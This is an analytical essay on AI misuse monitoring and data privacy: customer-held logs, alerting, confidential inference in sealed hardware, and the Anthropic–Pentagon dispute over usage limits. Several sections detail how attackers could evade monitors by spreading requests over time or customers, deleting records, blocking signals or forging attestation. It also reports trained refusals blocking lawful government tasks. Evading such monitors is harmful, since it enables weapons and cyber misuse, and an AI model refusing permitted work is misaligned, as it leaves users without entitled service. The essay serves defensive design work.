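Anthropic says that the businesses it worked with generally understood why retention helps, but that many in regulated industries found it difficult to use the models on those terms. It held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large banks helped define who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look. Any company would be very reluctant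 to lose such customers. Competition must also have mattered, since OpenAI did not impose a similar rule. But OpenAI's preview of 19 August cannot have been the only cause, because Bloomberg reported in the same month that Anthropic was already developing an alternative.

Anthropic announced that alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, eligible customers had ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic did not name Fable 5.2 in its offer. It has since added that model and Mythos 5.2 to its list of covered models.

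The interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the rule. Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and discard the data. Yet it allowed this for eligible businesses for nearly twelve weeks, even though it had cited stolen business credentials as one of the dangers. Anthropic could reasonably answer that Fable blocks the most dangerous tasks and that the offer did not extend to Mythos. But that defence implies that the company thought it could manage without cross-request monitoring on Fable for a while. An applicant seeking a similar exception could fairly cite this precedent.

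### Moving the records to the customer

With EFS, the customer still has to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in its own cloud account and encrypted with its own keys. After the model answers, the service writes an encrypted record to that account and deletes its temporary copy. The record may also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's software then scans the stored records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

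When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert record, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from storage or through the API. The record contains no prompts or responses. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that it includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. In September, Anthropic said these flags go directly to the customer. By November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, had told Metz that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

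Reports differ on what the customer's staff can read. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame, citing the documentation, writes that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly. Both could be true if the team uses the identifiers to find the same conversations in logs kept by its own programs. In that case, a customer without such logs would learn that there was a problem but couldn't tell what it was. Before relying on EFS, whoever sets the conditions should have the customer open a test alert and find the conversation that triggered it.

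Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two customers with EFS may have different protection. Exame reports that the system covers requests sent through Anthropic's main messaging interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The bank might therefore believe all its records were in its own account when a batch job had left some with Anthropic.

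OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way, though OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI has only the alert's category and severity when it decides whether to act against the account.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on the system for September 2026, but searches have not found one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how long the system retains information, how it groups requests or how often it is wrong. Private Inference, OpenAI's plan to hide text even during processing, is a separate project.

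| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's platform | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer; OpenAI in a version under development |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
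| Who gets the alert? | The provider's safety staff | The customer; Anthropic gets a version without content | The customer; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
| Who can read the transcript? | A few approved reviewers, after a flag | No one at Anthropic or the cloud company; reports differ on the customer's staff | The customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it |
| Who can cut off access? | Anthropic or the cloud company, after reading the evidence | The customer; Anthropic or the cloud company, without seeing the text | The customer; OpenAI, on the strength of the signal |

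In August, Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic adopted nearly the same position as OpenAI. They now differ mostly in what happens after an alert, when Anthropic gives more weight to the customer's own review.

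Customer-held keys give the customer limited protection. The monitor has to decrypt the records to analyse them, so the customer must let the provider's software use the keys. The customer is still protected in that it can withdraw this permission if it no longer trusts the provider, but monitoring then stops. A sensible contract would make monitoring a condition of service, so that the model stops answering soon after the software loses access to the records. The model should also stop answering if records go missing, because a customer that controls the storage can delete them.

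### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen its key. A bank, for example, wants to stop the thief, knows which employee or program should be using the key, and can often tell within an hour whether the requests were its own. It can also use the alerts to catch a dishonest employee, unless he works on the security team that reads them.

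The arrangement works badly if the customer is dishonest. Suppose a front company passes the provider's checks and starts planning an attack. The monitor detects this and sends the company a notice that its activity looks like offensive cyber work, with the identifiers of the conversations that triggered it. The company now knows what to avoid. It can also tell the provider that it was testing its own network, and the provider can't check this claim because it doesn't have the text of the conversations.

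Anthropic's decision to send itself a copy of each alert closes part of this gap. It can see that the front company has had four serious alerts in a month and compare that number with the record of similar companies. OpenAI can do the same with its signal. A provider that has only categories and counts can justify closing an account after repeated alerts but seldom after one, and the front company may want only one successful attack.

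Providers could reduce the problem by setting terms according to how much a customer has to lose. A large bank can safely receive every alert immediately. For a new company with few assets, the provider could insist on ordinary retention, or at least withhold the most serious alerts from the customer until the provider's own staff have considered them. It could also require the customer to agree in advance to let an independent examiner read the flagged conversations if serious alerts recur. A customer that refuses would lose access to the most capable models, but would not have to reveal anything. Honest customers might still object to delayed alerts, because a delay helps a thief who really has stolen their key.

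### Appealing against an alert without content

A provider that receives an alert without the text must decide how to respond with little evidence. On the figures above, more than half of all alerts are false even after two independent reviews, so if OpenAI suspended the bank after every alert, it would usually punish an innocent customer. But the alerts would achieve little if OpenAI always accepted the bank's explanation.

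OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and may choose to share information if they want to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* observes that the company has said nothing else about false positives. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals among their challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. To prove its innocence, a customer may have to give up the confidentiality it paid for. A law firm may not be free to do so, because the secrets belong to its clients.

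The bank could choose what to disclose and leave out the worst part. Monitoring software could prevent this by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, for each flagged conversation. Anyone who later receives the text can repeat the calculation, and if the bank has changed a single word, the codes will not match. The hash of a long conversation reveals practically nothing about its content. An outside lawyer whom both sides trust could then read the conversation at the bank's office, use the hash to confirm that it was the flagged one, and report only whether the alert was justified.

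Ordinary cases need a faster method. On Bedrock, AWS emails the customer when it detects possible abuse, asks about the use, and may suspend a customer that does not respond. This method suits alerts that do not include the content of requests. The provider can freeze the one suspicious key, leave the bank's other programs running, and ask for a reply within a day from a named member of the security team. If a thief has stolen the key, the bank will probably be grateful. If an honest engineer was using it, the engineer loses a day at most. A dishonest customer will answer promptly, so the provider should track how often each customer has had to explain an alert.

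### How long the memory lasts, and where it stops

The monitor may not look back over the full 30 days for which traffic is stored. Anthropic says that EFS analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but, as Help Net Security notes, does not give the window's length. Turow told Metz that the software carries out occasional 15-minute scans, which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. If it covers only 15 minutes of traffic, an attacker might avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer period.

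The earlier calculation shows how much the length of the window matters. If the thief makes one revealing request every three days, a 30-day window contains ten of them and the probability of an attack rises to about 37 per cent, while a seven-day window contains at most three and the probability stays below 0.03 per cent. If the thief makes only one such request a week, even a 30-day window contains no more than five, and the probability is about 0.2 per cent.

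A long window therefore forces a patient thief to work slowly, though it does not stop him. In the meantime, the bank may replace the key, or the software maker may repair the flaw he hopes to use. A provider could lengthen the window without keeping text for longer by storing a suspicion score for each key after it deletes the conversations. A score reveals far less than a summary, so cautious customers might let the provider keep it for a year. But without the text, the provider cannot recalculate the score when it learns about a new method of attack.

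An attacker can also spread requests over several customers. Suppose a thief holds keys from a bank, a hospital, an airline and a retailer, and makes three revealing requests with each. Judged from any one customer's records, the probability of an attack stays below 0.03 per cent, but it would be 84 per cent if the monitor could combine all twelve requests.

The 30-day rule makes such detection possible in principle for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, because the company holds all their records. Bedrock customers' text stays with AWS, so a thief who used one key there and another on Google's platform would already leave records with two companies. Under EFS, each customer has its own storage and keys. Anthropic says good detection must correlate data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect. Neither company explains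 in its announcement whether the software can link accounts belonging to different customers.

This may be the largest loss in moving from central records to customer-held ones. The provider can recover some of it from data it keeps anyway. If requests using four customers' keys suddenly come from the same network address, software can detect this without reading any text, though a careful thief will use a different address for each key. The provider could also have the monitor reduce each session to a numerical description of its subject and compare these descriptions across customers. This would catch more misuse, but a description detailed enough to identify the thief's project might also reveal that two law firms are working on the same secret merger. Customers should know about any such comparison before they agree to it.

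A large attack does not always need several customers' keys. The 50 organisations in Anthropic's threat report were targets, and an attacker can reach many targets from one account. EFS could detect such an operation within one customer's records. But a developer that uses customer-held records should still assume that it will miss attackers who split their work between customers, unless it can show otherwise.

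### The records as a target

Stored prompts are valuable to thieves. The engineers who ask a model to find flaws in the bank's login pages create a list of those flaws, which may be most useful to an attacker in the days before the bank repairs them. Anthropic acknowledged this danger when it introduced its rule, and by July it was referring customers to a technical white paper on threats to the retained data.

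With 30-day retention, a thief who copies the store once gets at most 30 days of text, while an intruder who stays unnoticed for another 60 days gets 90. Shortening retention to ten days would reduce these amounts to 10 and 70 days. Once an intruder is inside, discovering the break-in quickly therefore matters more than the retention period. To help detect a break-in, a provider can plant canaries, which are invented records containing, for instance, a password that nobody has any reason to use. If someone tries the password, the provider knows that a thief has read the records. A canary gives no warning if the thief only reads what he has stolen, so the lack of a warning does not prove that the store is safe.

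When a provider holds the records of thousands of companies, a single break-in could expose all of them. If customers store their own records, a thief would have to break into each customer separately. But many customers protect their systems less well than a large AI company or cloud provider does, so a leak may be more likely, even though the worst possible leak is smaller. Keeping monitoring records adds only modest risk for the bank if its own programs already log the same conversations, but it creates a new risk for a firm that keeps no other copy.

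Customer-held records can also fail in the case they should help with most, the theft of the bank's API key. The thief may have got the key by breaking into the bank's cloud account, and the monitoring records may be in the same account. He could then delete them, or shut the monitor out by changing the permissions on the keys. He could not do that to records held at Anthropic. The bank can protect itself by keeping the records in a separate account with different administrators, and by using storage that blocks deletion for 30 days. A developer that accepts customer-held records in place of its own could reasonably require both.

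## Running the model and its safeguards in sealed hardware

Customer-held keys protect the bank's prompts in storage, but the model still needs the plain text while it generates an answer. During those seconds, anyone who controls the machine could copy the text from its memory. Confidential inference prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware seals off from everything else. The seal also shuts out the developer's safety staff and any outside monitoring software, so a developer that wants safeguards has to build them into the sealed software.

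*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design for three parties that are assumed not to trust one another. The model owner has the weights, the data owner (here the bank) has the prompts, and the host, usually a cloud company, runs the machines.

### From sealed memory to encrypted answer

When the host starts the TEE, the processor isolates the TEE's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it. The processor also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. The sealed software can communicate with the outside only through a fixed channel that the host provides.

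The hardware then measures the software by hashing the program and the system beneath it, so any alteration to either changes the measurements. The hardware puts these measurements in an attestation document and signs it. Anyone who trusts the chip's signature can then tell which software is running.

The host has the weights only in encrypted form and cannot use them until the trusted execution environment (TEE) obtains the decryption key. To request the key, the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation document, which it sends to a key service. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement of the TEE's software in the document with a policy listing the software the model owner has approved. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only this TEE can use it. If someone has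 altered the software, the service refuses to release the key.

Before sending anything, the bank's program similarly checks the attestation document, then encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer for the bank before sending it.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Its own weights, the attestation document, and any signal the sealed software sends it | Prompts and answers |
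| Data owner | Its own prompts and answers, and the attestation document | The weights |
| Host | Encrypted traffic, with its timing and size | Readable prompts, answers or weights |

The system in the table protects both the weights and the data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system may protect only one. If the cloud company decrypts prompts when they arrive and passes the plain text to the TEE, the weights are still safe, but it can read everything the bank writes. A seller could truthfully call this confidential computing, so a customer needs to ask where the prompt is first decrypted.

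Sealed hardware can also keep customers' text from being disclosed in lawsuits against the provider. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A provider that has never held readable text cannot produce it. A court might still order the provider to change its software for future requests, but the bank's program would reject the changed software's measurement until the bank approved it.

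### A classifier inside the seal

The white paper's design could easily include misuse classifiers, though the paper does not discuss them. The developer can add a classifier to the sealed program, route every prompt and answer through it, and tell the key service to approve only that version. If a customer removes the classifier, the program's measurement changes and the key service withholds the weights. The developer therefore knows that the safeguard runs on every request without reading any of them. The customer can check the program to confirm that only the agreed safety signal leaves the sealed hardware.

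This works only if the measurement covers the classifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. The attestation document for such a loader would not show which classifier, if any, it had loaded. If the developer put the classifier itself in the readable program, the measurement would cover it, but an attacker could copy it and practise against it in private. The developer could instead encrypt the classifier, as it does the weights, and write the classifier's hash into the measured program. The program would then start only with that classifier.

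The customer also needs a limit on how much information each signal can carry. If a signal consists of one of eight categories and one of four severities, there are 32 possible signals, and each can carry log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Dishonest software could leak a random ten-character password, which contains about 66 bits, in 14 signals. The customer should receive a copy of every signal and have someone inspect the code that produces them. Capping the number of signals would also help, although a low cap could suppress real warnings during an attack.

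None of this stops a thief who has the bank's API key. The thief's program can check the attestation document and get an encrypted connection just as the bank's program can. To link the thief's questions to one another, the sealed software would have to remember earlier requests, but some current TEEs have no storage that survives a restart. The software could save an encrypted suspicion score outside the TEE, but the host could replace today's score with yesterday's. A developer that relies on such a score needs a way to detect the substitution, such as a counter on its own servers that only increases.

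OpenAI intends to offer sealed processing alongside Private Safety Processing. It has not announced how the two will exchange data, though this matters a great deal for the thief's case.

### What the signature proves

Attestation proves which code is running, but not how well that code detects misuse. A classifier that misses 90% of attacks gets just as valid a signature as one that misses 1%. The developer therefore has to test the classifier separately and make sure the key service approves only the tested version.

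Attestation makes tests of safeguards more useful to outsiders. An auditor who tests an ordinary hosted model's classifier in March may have no way to know whether the provider still uses it in April. If the system is sealed, the auditor can publish the hash of the tested version, and every customer can compare it with the hash in the attestation document.

A hash is informative only if someone can match it to readable source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all three parties to be able to audit the source. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and gets exactly the same program. If only the model owner builds the program, the bank cannot rule out a hidden function that copies its prompts.

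NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's documentation for sealed deployments, is less demanding. It calls for the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without necessarily reading each other's code. It reserves source review and outside audits for deployments that need high assurance, such as those handling regulated data. This compromise is reasonable for ordinary office work, but a customer that accepts a safety signal without any code review is again relying on the developer's promise, which it hoped to avoid.

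### Documented designs and announced products

The white paper gives design principles and a sketch of the components. It is good evidence that Anthropic had worked through the problem by June 2025, but it does not establish that Claude runs this way for any customer.

NVIDIA documents a more specific case, in which a developer supplies a proprietary model to run on a customer's premises. The customer decides which data enter and how long to keep outputs and logs. A separate key-release authority gives the model's keys only to approved software. The people who run the machines do not see the weights or the decrypted memory.

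This design protects the developer's property better than it protects a safety signal. The customer controls the system's outbound network connections, so it can block the signal without touching the measured software. NVIDIA states that the operator can also stop the workload or cut off the network. A developer could make the sealed program stop answering unless it regularly receives a signed acknowledgement from the developer's server, but a network failure would then shut down the model for an honest hospital as well.

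Apple's Private Cloud Compute already serves the public, handling requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the user's device sends data only to a server whose measurement appears in a public log. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Google and Meta also have sealed systems in production. These services are strong evidence that the method can work in a mass product, but weaker evidence about misuse, because an assistant that summarises messages is far less attractive to a thief than a model that can write exploits.

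OpenAI's Private Inference comes closest to what the bank would want, and the public knows least about it. OpenAI first showed it at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and announced the alpha test on 25 November. Faisal reports that the service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", and that the product page lists an API preview that companies can register for. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* likens this to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud.

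The comparison with Apple is premature. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works technically, who is testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who controls the release of keys, whether a misuse classifier is part of the measured software, or which signals leave the TEE. Anyone assessing a deployment on Private Inference should ask for written answers to those questions and should not treat the product's name as evidence either way.

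### Attacks on the hardware

The arrangement depends on the chip's isolation and its signature. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, describes the aim of a TEE as making data theft more trouble than it is worth, rather than impossible.

Some attacks bypass the isolation and may expose a prompt or a key even if the sealed program has no faults. In a side-channel attack, another program on the machine infers secrets from indirect traces, such as how the sealed program uses memory that both share. In a cold boot attack, someone with physical access restarts the machine and reads what is left in its memory chips.

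Forging an attestation document is worse for the developer. An attacker who steals a signing key, or finds a flaw that produces false signatures, can make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one. The key service would then release the weights to that computer, where the attacker can read them. The attacker can delete the classifier and keep the model permanently, even if the developer later changes its policy.

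NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against side-channel or physical attacks, so security also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In a cloud company's data centre, the host's staff can touch the hardware, and both the bank's secrets and the developer's weights depend on their honesty. On the customer's premises, the people with access are the customer's own employees, whom the developer is trying to keep from the weights. The white paper cites a RAND report that recommends protection against physical attack when the theft of a model would be especially dangerous. A standard sealed server on a customer's premises would need further measures, such as tamper detection and a guarded room, to meet that requirement.

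The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, so a provider typically has to spread them over several accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data inside the chip. With others, the text travels unencrypted between the main processor and the accelerator. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the connections between accelerators. For a frontier model, those connections carry intermediate results computed from the prompt, so a reviewer should ask how the provider protects them.

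An attacker may find the key service easier to break than the chip. If the key service runs in the developer's cloud account, a thief who takes over an administrator's login could edit the policy, approve his own program and obtain the weights. The cloud company that hosts the service might be able to bypass the policy too. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the keys inside a TEE and recording every key release. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

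### Updating the classifier

Developers change their classifiers often, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters. In a sealed system, each change produces a new measurement, and every customer that has pinned the old measurement will reject the new software until someone approves it.

If a bank takes three weeks to review an update, a newly discovered jailbreak may keep working there for that long. The developer could avoid the delay by asking customers to accept any classifier it has signed. It could then distribute a fix within hours, but it could also change what the classifier detects, say from weapons to leaked trade secrets, without the bank noticing.

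A workable compromise would separate the classifier from the code that sends the signal. The customer would approve the sending code by its exact hash, so the signal's format and maximum frequency could not change without the customer's consent. The developer could replace the classifier quickly, provided that it recorded each version in a public log and an independent reviewer examined the versions afterwards. The customer would learn of an abusive change only after the fact, but the damage would be limited to what the narrow signal could carry.

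The developer also has to retire old versions. The white paper warns of attacks that deliberately run an outdated program with a known flaw because the key service still accepts it. A customer could do the same with an old classifier whose weaknesses are public. Removing the old version's measurement from the policy prevents new machines from loading the weights with it, but a machine that already has them can keep running. If the sealed program must renew its permission every 24 hours and erase the weights when renewal fails, an outdated classifier can run for at most about a day after it is withdrawn. A shorter renewal period would reduce that time but make the service more fragile.

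### Errors that engineers cannot look at

In an ordinary service, an engineer may be able to check the record to find out why a classifier blocked a hospital's legitimate request, but in a TEE the engineer has no record and no debugger. Turning on a debugging mode to investigate is dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the TEE can decrypt the weights in that mode, an attacker can probably obtain them outside the TEE as well.

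The sealed software can report totals instead. A developer might run a new classifier silently alongside the old one and learn that, in 100,000 requests, the old one flagged 50 and the new one 80. The totals would not show whether the additional flagged requests came from thieves or from engineers doing legitimate work. To learn that, the developer needs people to label real examples, which only the customer can supply. A contract could require the customer to review a random sample of flags each month and report how many were mistaken. The count would be useful if the customer were honest, but a dishonest customer would presumably report that every flag was mistaken.

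Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Sealed hardware can make one part of an appeal easier. The TEE can sign the hash of the flagged text together with the classifier's version and score. An examiner who receives the text from the customer can then run the same version and check that it produces the same score. This shows what the classifier did, but not whether the request was legitimate.

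Incidents are harder because the victim may not be the customer. If someone uses the model to shut down a power company, investigators will want to know what else the attacker asked. The developer has nothing to give them, and the customer may have deleted its logs or may itself be the attacker. An emergency method of opening records could help, for example one that needs keys from both the developer and an independent body. Customers would know about it in advance because it would be part of the measured code. Many of them would object, since it would also attract thieves and give governments a convenient way to get the records. It would work only if the system had kept those records.

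### Speed and capacity

Encrypting data entering and leaving the accelerator takes time, and the safeguards must also run inside the sealed hardware. The white paper gives no measurements of the slowdown, so a customer should test it on its own workload. A probe that needs little compute suits this setting better than a large separate classifier, which would occupy scarce protected hardware. Rerouting a risky request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, requires that the weaker model also run in a TEE. Otherwise, the prompts flagged as most suspicious would leave the protected environment.

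Capacity is the more visible constraint for now. Faisal reports that OpenAI is still expanding its supply of confidential computing before a wider release, and has not given a date for that release. A provider with too few suitable machines cannot send the overflow to ordinary servers, because the customer's software would refuse to encrypt prompts for them. The bank might face queues at busy times, or have to decide in advance which work may go through the normal service.

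Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for sealed hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so someone can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 5 and get an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers. In principle, a host could run a whole model this way and never decrypt the prompt. But each operation takes far more computation on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones, and a large model performs a huge number of operations for every token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that the technique is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services need. It would also make misuse harder to detect. If only the customer holds the key, a classifier that works on the encrypted prompt produces an encrypted verdict, which the developer cannot read unless the customer agrees to decrypt it.

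## Deployments outside the developer's reach

A developer can still receive a safety signal from a sealed server, but not from a classified network, an isolated server room or a downloaded copy of the weights. It can set conditions for these three deployments only before it hands the model over. Afterwards, it depends on other people to tell it whether the conditions were followed.

### The dispute over Claude in the Defense Department

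In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had forbidden certain uses but could not see whether they took place. It therefore faced the same practical difficulty as with criminal misuse, although the department regarded the disputed uses as lawful.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

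Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. It could change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before they approve it. The department knew about the limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

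In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the department asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

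On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws.

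### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it produced no evidence that the company could do so and later backed away from the claim. On 4 March, after the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

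The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. The court applied section 4713 of Title 41, which covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" the design of a product so as to disrupt its use. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

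The courts applied different statutes and assessed control at different points in time. Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once it is on a classified network, but it decides beforehand what the model will refuse. For any developer that gets no information back about how its model is used, trained refusals are the only safeguard it can be sure of having installed, and an appeals court has now accepted them as grounds for excluding a supplier.

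The exclusion from defence work therefore stands for now, though the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer had said the department intended to finish removing Claude by 30 September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases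 are weak evidence for a forecast.

### The objection to a supplier's veto

Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Part of this objection is hard to answer, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over a software company. Under Secretary Emil Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time when it needed an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the proposal was a bad one, because an officer under attack cannot wait for an executive to pick up the phone.

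The government was also worried about predictability. A commander has good reason to fear a tool that may refuse an order halfway through a task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

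These arguments count against a supplier that decides case by case, but less against one that sets a fixed limit the customer knows before it signs. That customer can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Buying elsewhere helps less if every capable supplier insists on the same limit, and a handful of companies would then be making military policy. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) makes a similar point, although the digital rights group supported Anthropic in court. It blames Congress for leaving the public's privacy to "the whims of private companies".

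Developers can address the concern about predictability without giving up their limits. Claude once refused prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov. A developer could give each government customer a list of what the model will refuse, with test prompts, and agree on exceptions before handing the model over. The department already tests each model, so it could check the list itself.

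### How a breach would come to light

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes except mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only where law or department policy already requires human control. In March the parties added that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons.

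OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the models, which run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. It operates its own safeguards there, including classifiers it can update, and its employees with security clearances work alongside the department. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the District Court describes, but he was writing about a rival that had just won the business.

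| Promised limit | What supports it | How the developer could learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Contract | Someone in the department, a contractor or the press reveals it |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Contract | The same, or an accident that becomes public |
| Anthropic: no help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Refusals trained into Claude | No route on a classified network, even if a jailbreak succeeds |
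| OpenAI: no mass domestic surveillance | Contract, classifiers, cleared staff | A flag or an employee's observation, if secrecy rules let it reach someone who can act |
| OpenAI: no directing of autonomous weapons | Contract, cloud-only delivery, cleared staff | Staff notice that someone has connected the model to a weapon |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes automated decisions | Contract, classifiers, cleared staff | Staff learn how the department uses the model's scores |

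On paper, OpenAI has more chances to notice a breach than Anthropic had, but they may not help much in detecting surveillance. Suppose an analyst gives the model 10,000 phone records and asks which of the owners attended a certain meeting. A classifier can detect that the model is analysing phone records, but it can't determine whether the owners are Americans, whether a court approved the search, or what the analyst intends. A cleared employee might know all this and still be forbidden to tell OpenAI's uncleared executives. Cloud-only delivery is a firmer limit. It keeps the model from running on a drone that has lost its connection, though the department could still use the cloud version to choose targets.

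Informal channels also carry a risk, because a developer that hears of a possible breach through them now has reason to keep quiet. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what troubled the executive, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the incident among his reasons for the designation, and the D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over a military operation in its ruling.

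A contract could name an official with the right clearance, such as the department's inspector general, to take the developer's questions. It should also specify that asking a question does not suspend any use of the model. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, so the inspector general could review them and give Anthropic a yearly count of serious cases without describing any operation. If the department refused even that, the developer would be relying on trust and should admit it instead of calling the limit a safeguard.

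### Licences on a customer's own servers

A developer can negotiate deployment conditions more easily with a private customer than with an army. If a bank runs the model on an isolated server in its own building, a stolen API key is useless from outside. But an intruder who gets into the building's network may be able to copy the weights and use them for as long as they keep the copy.

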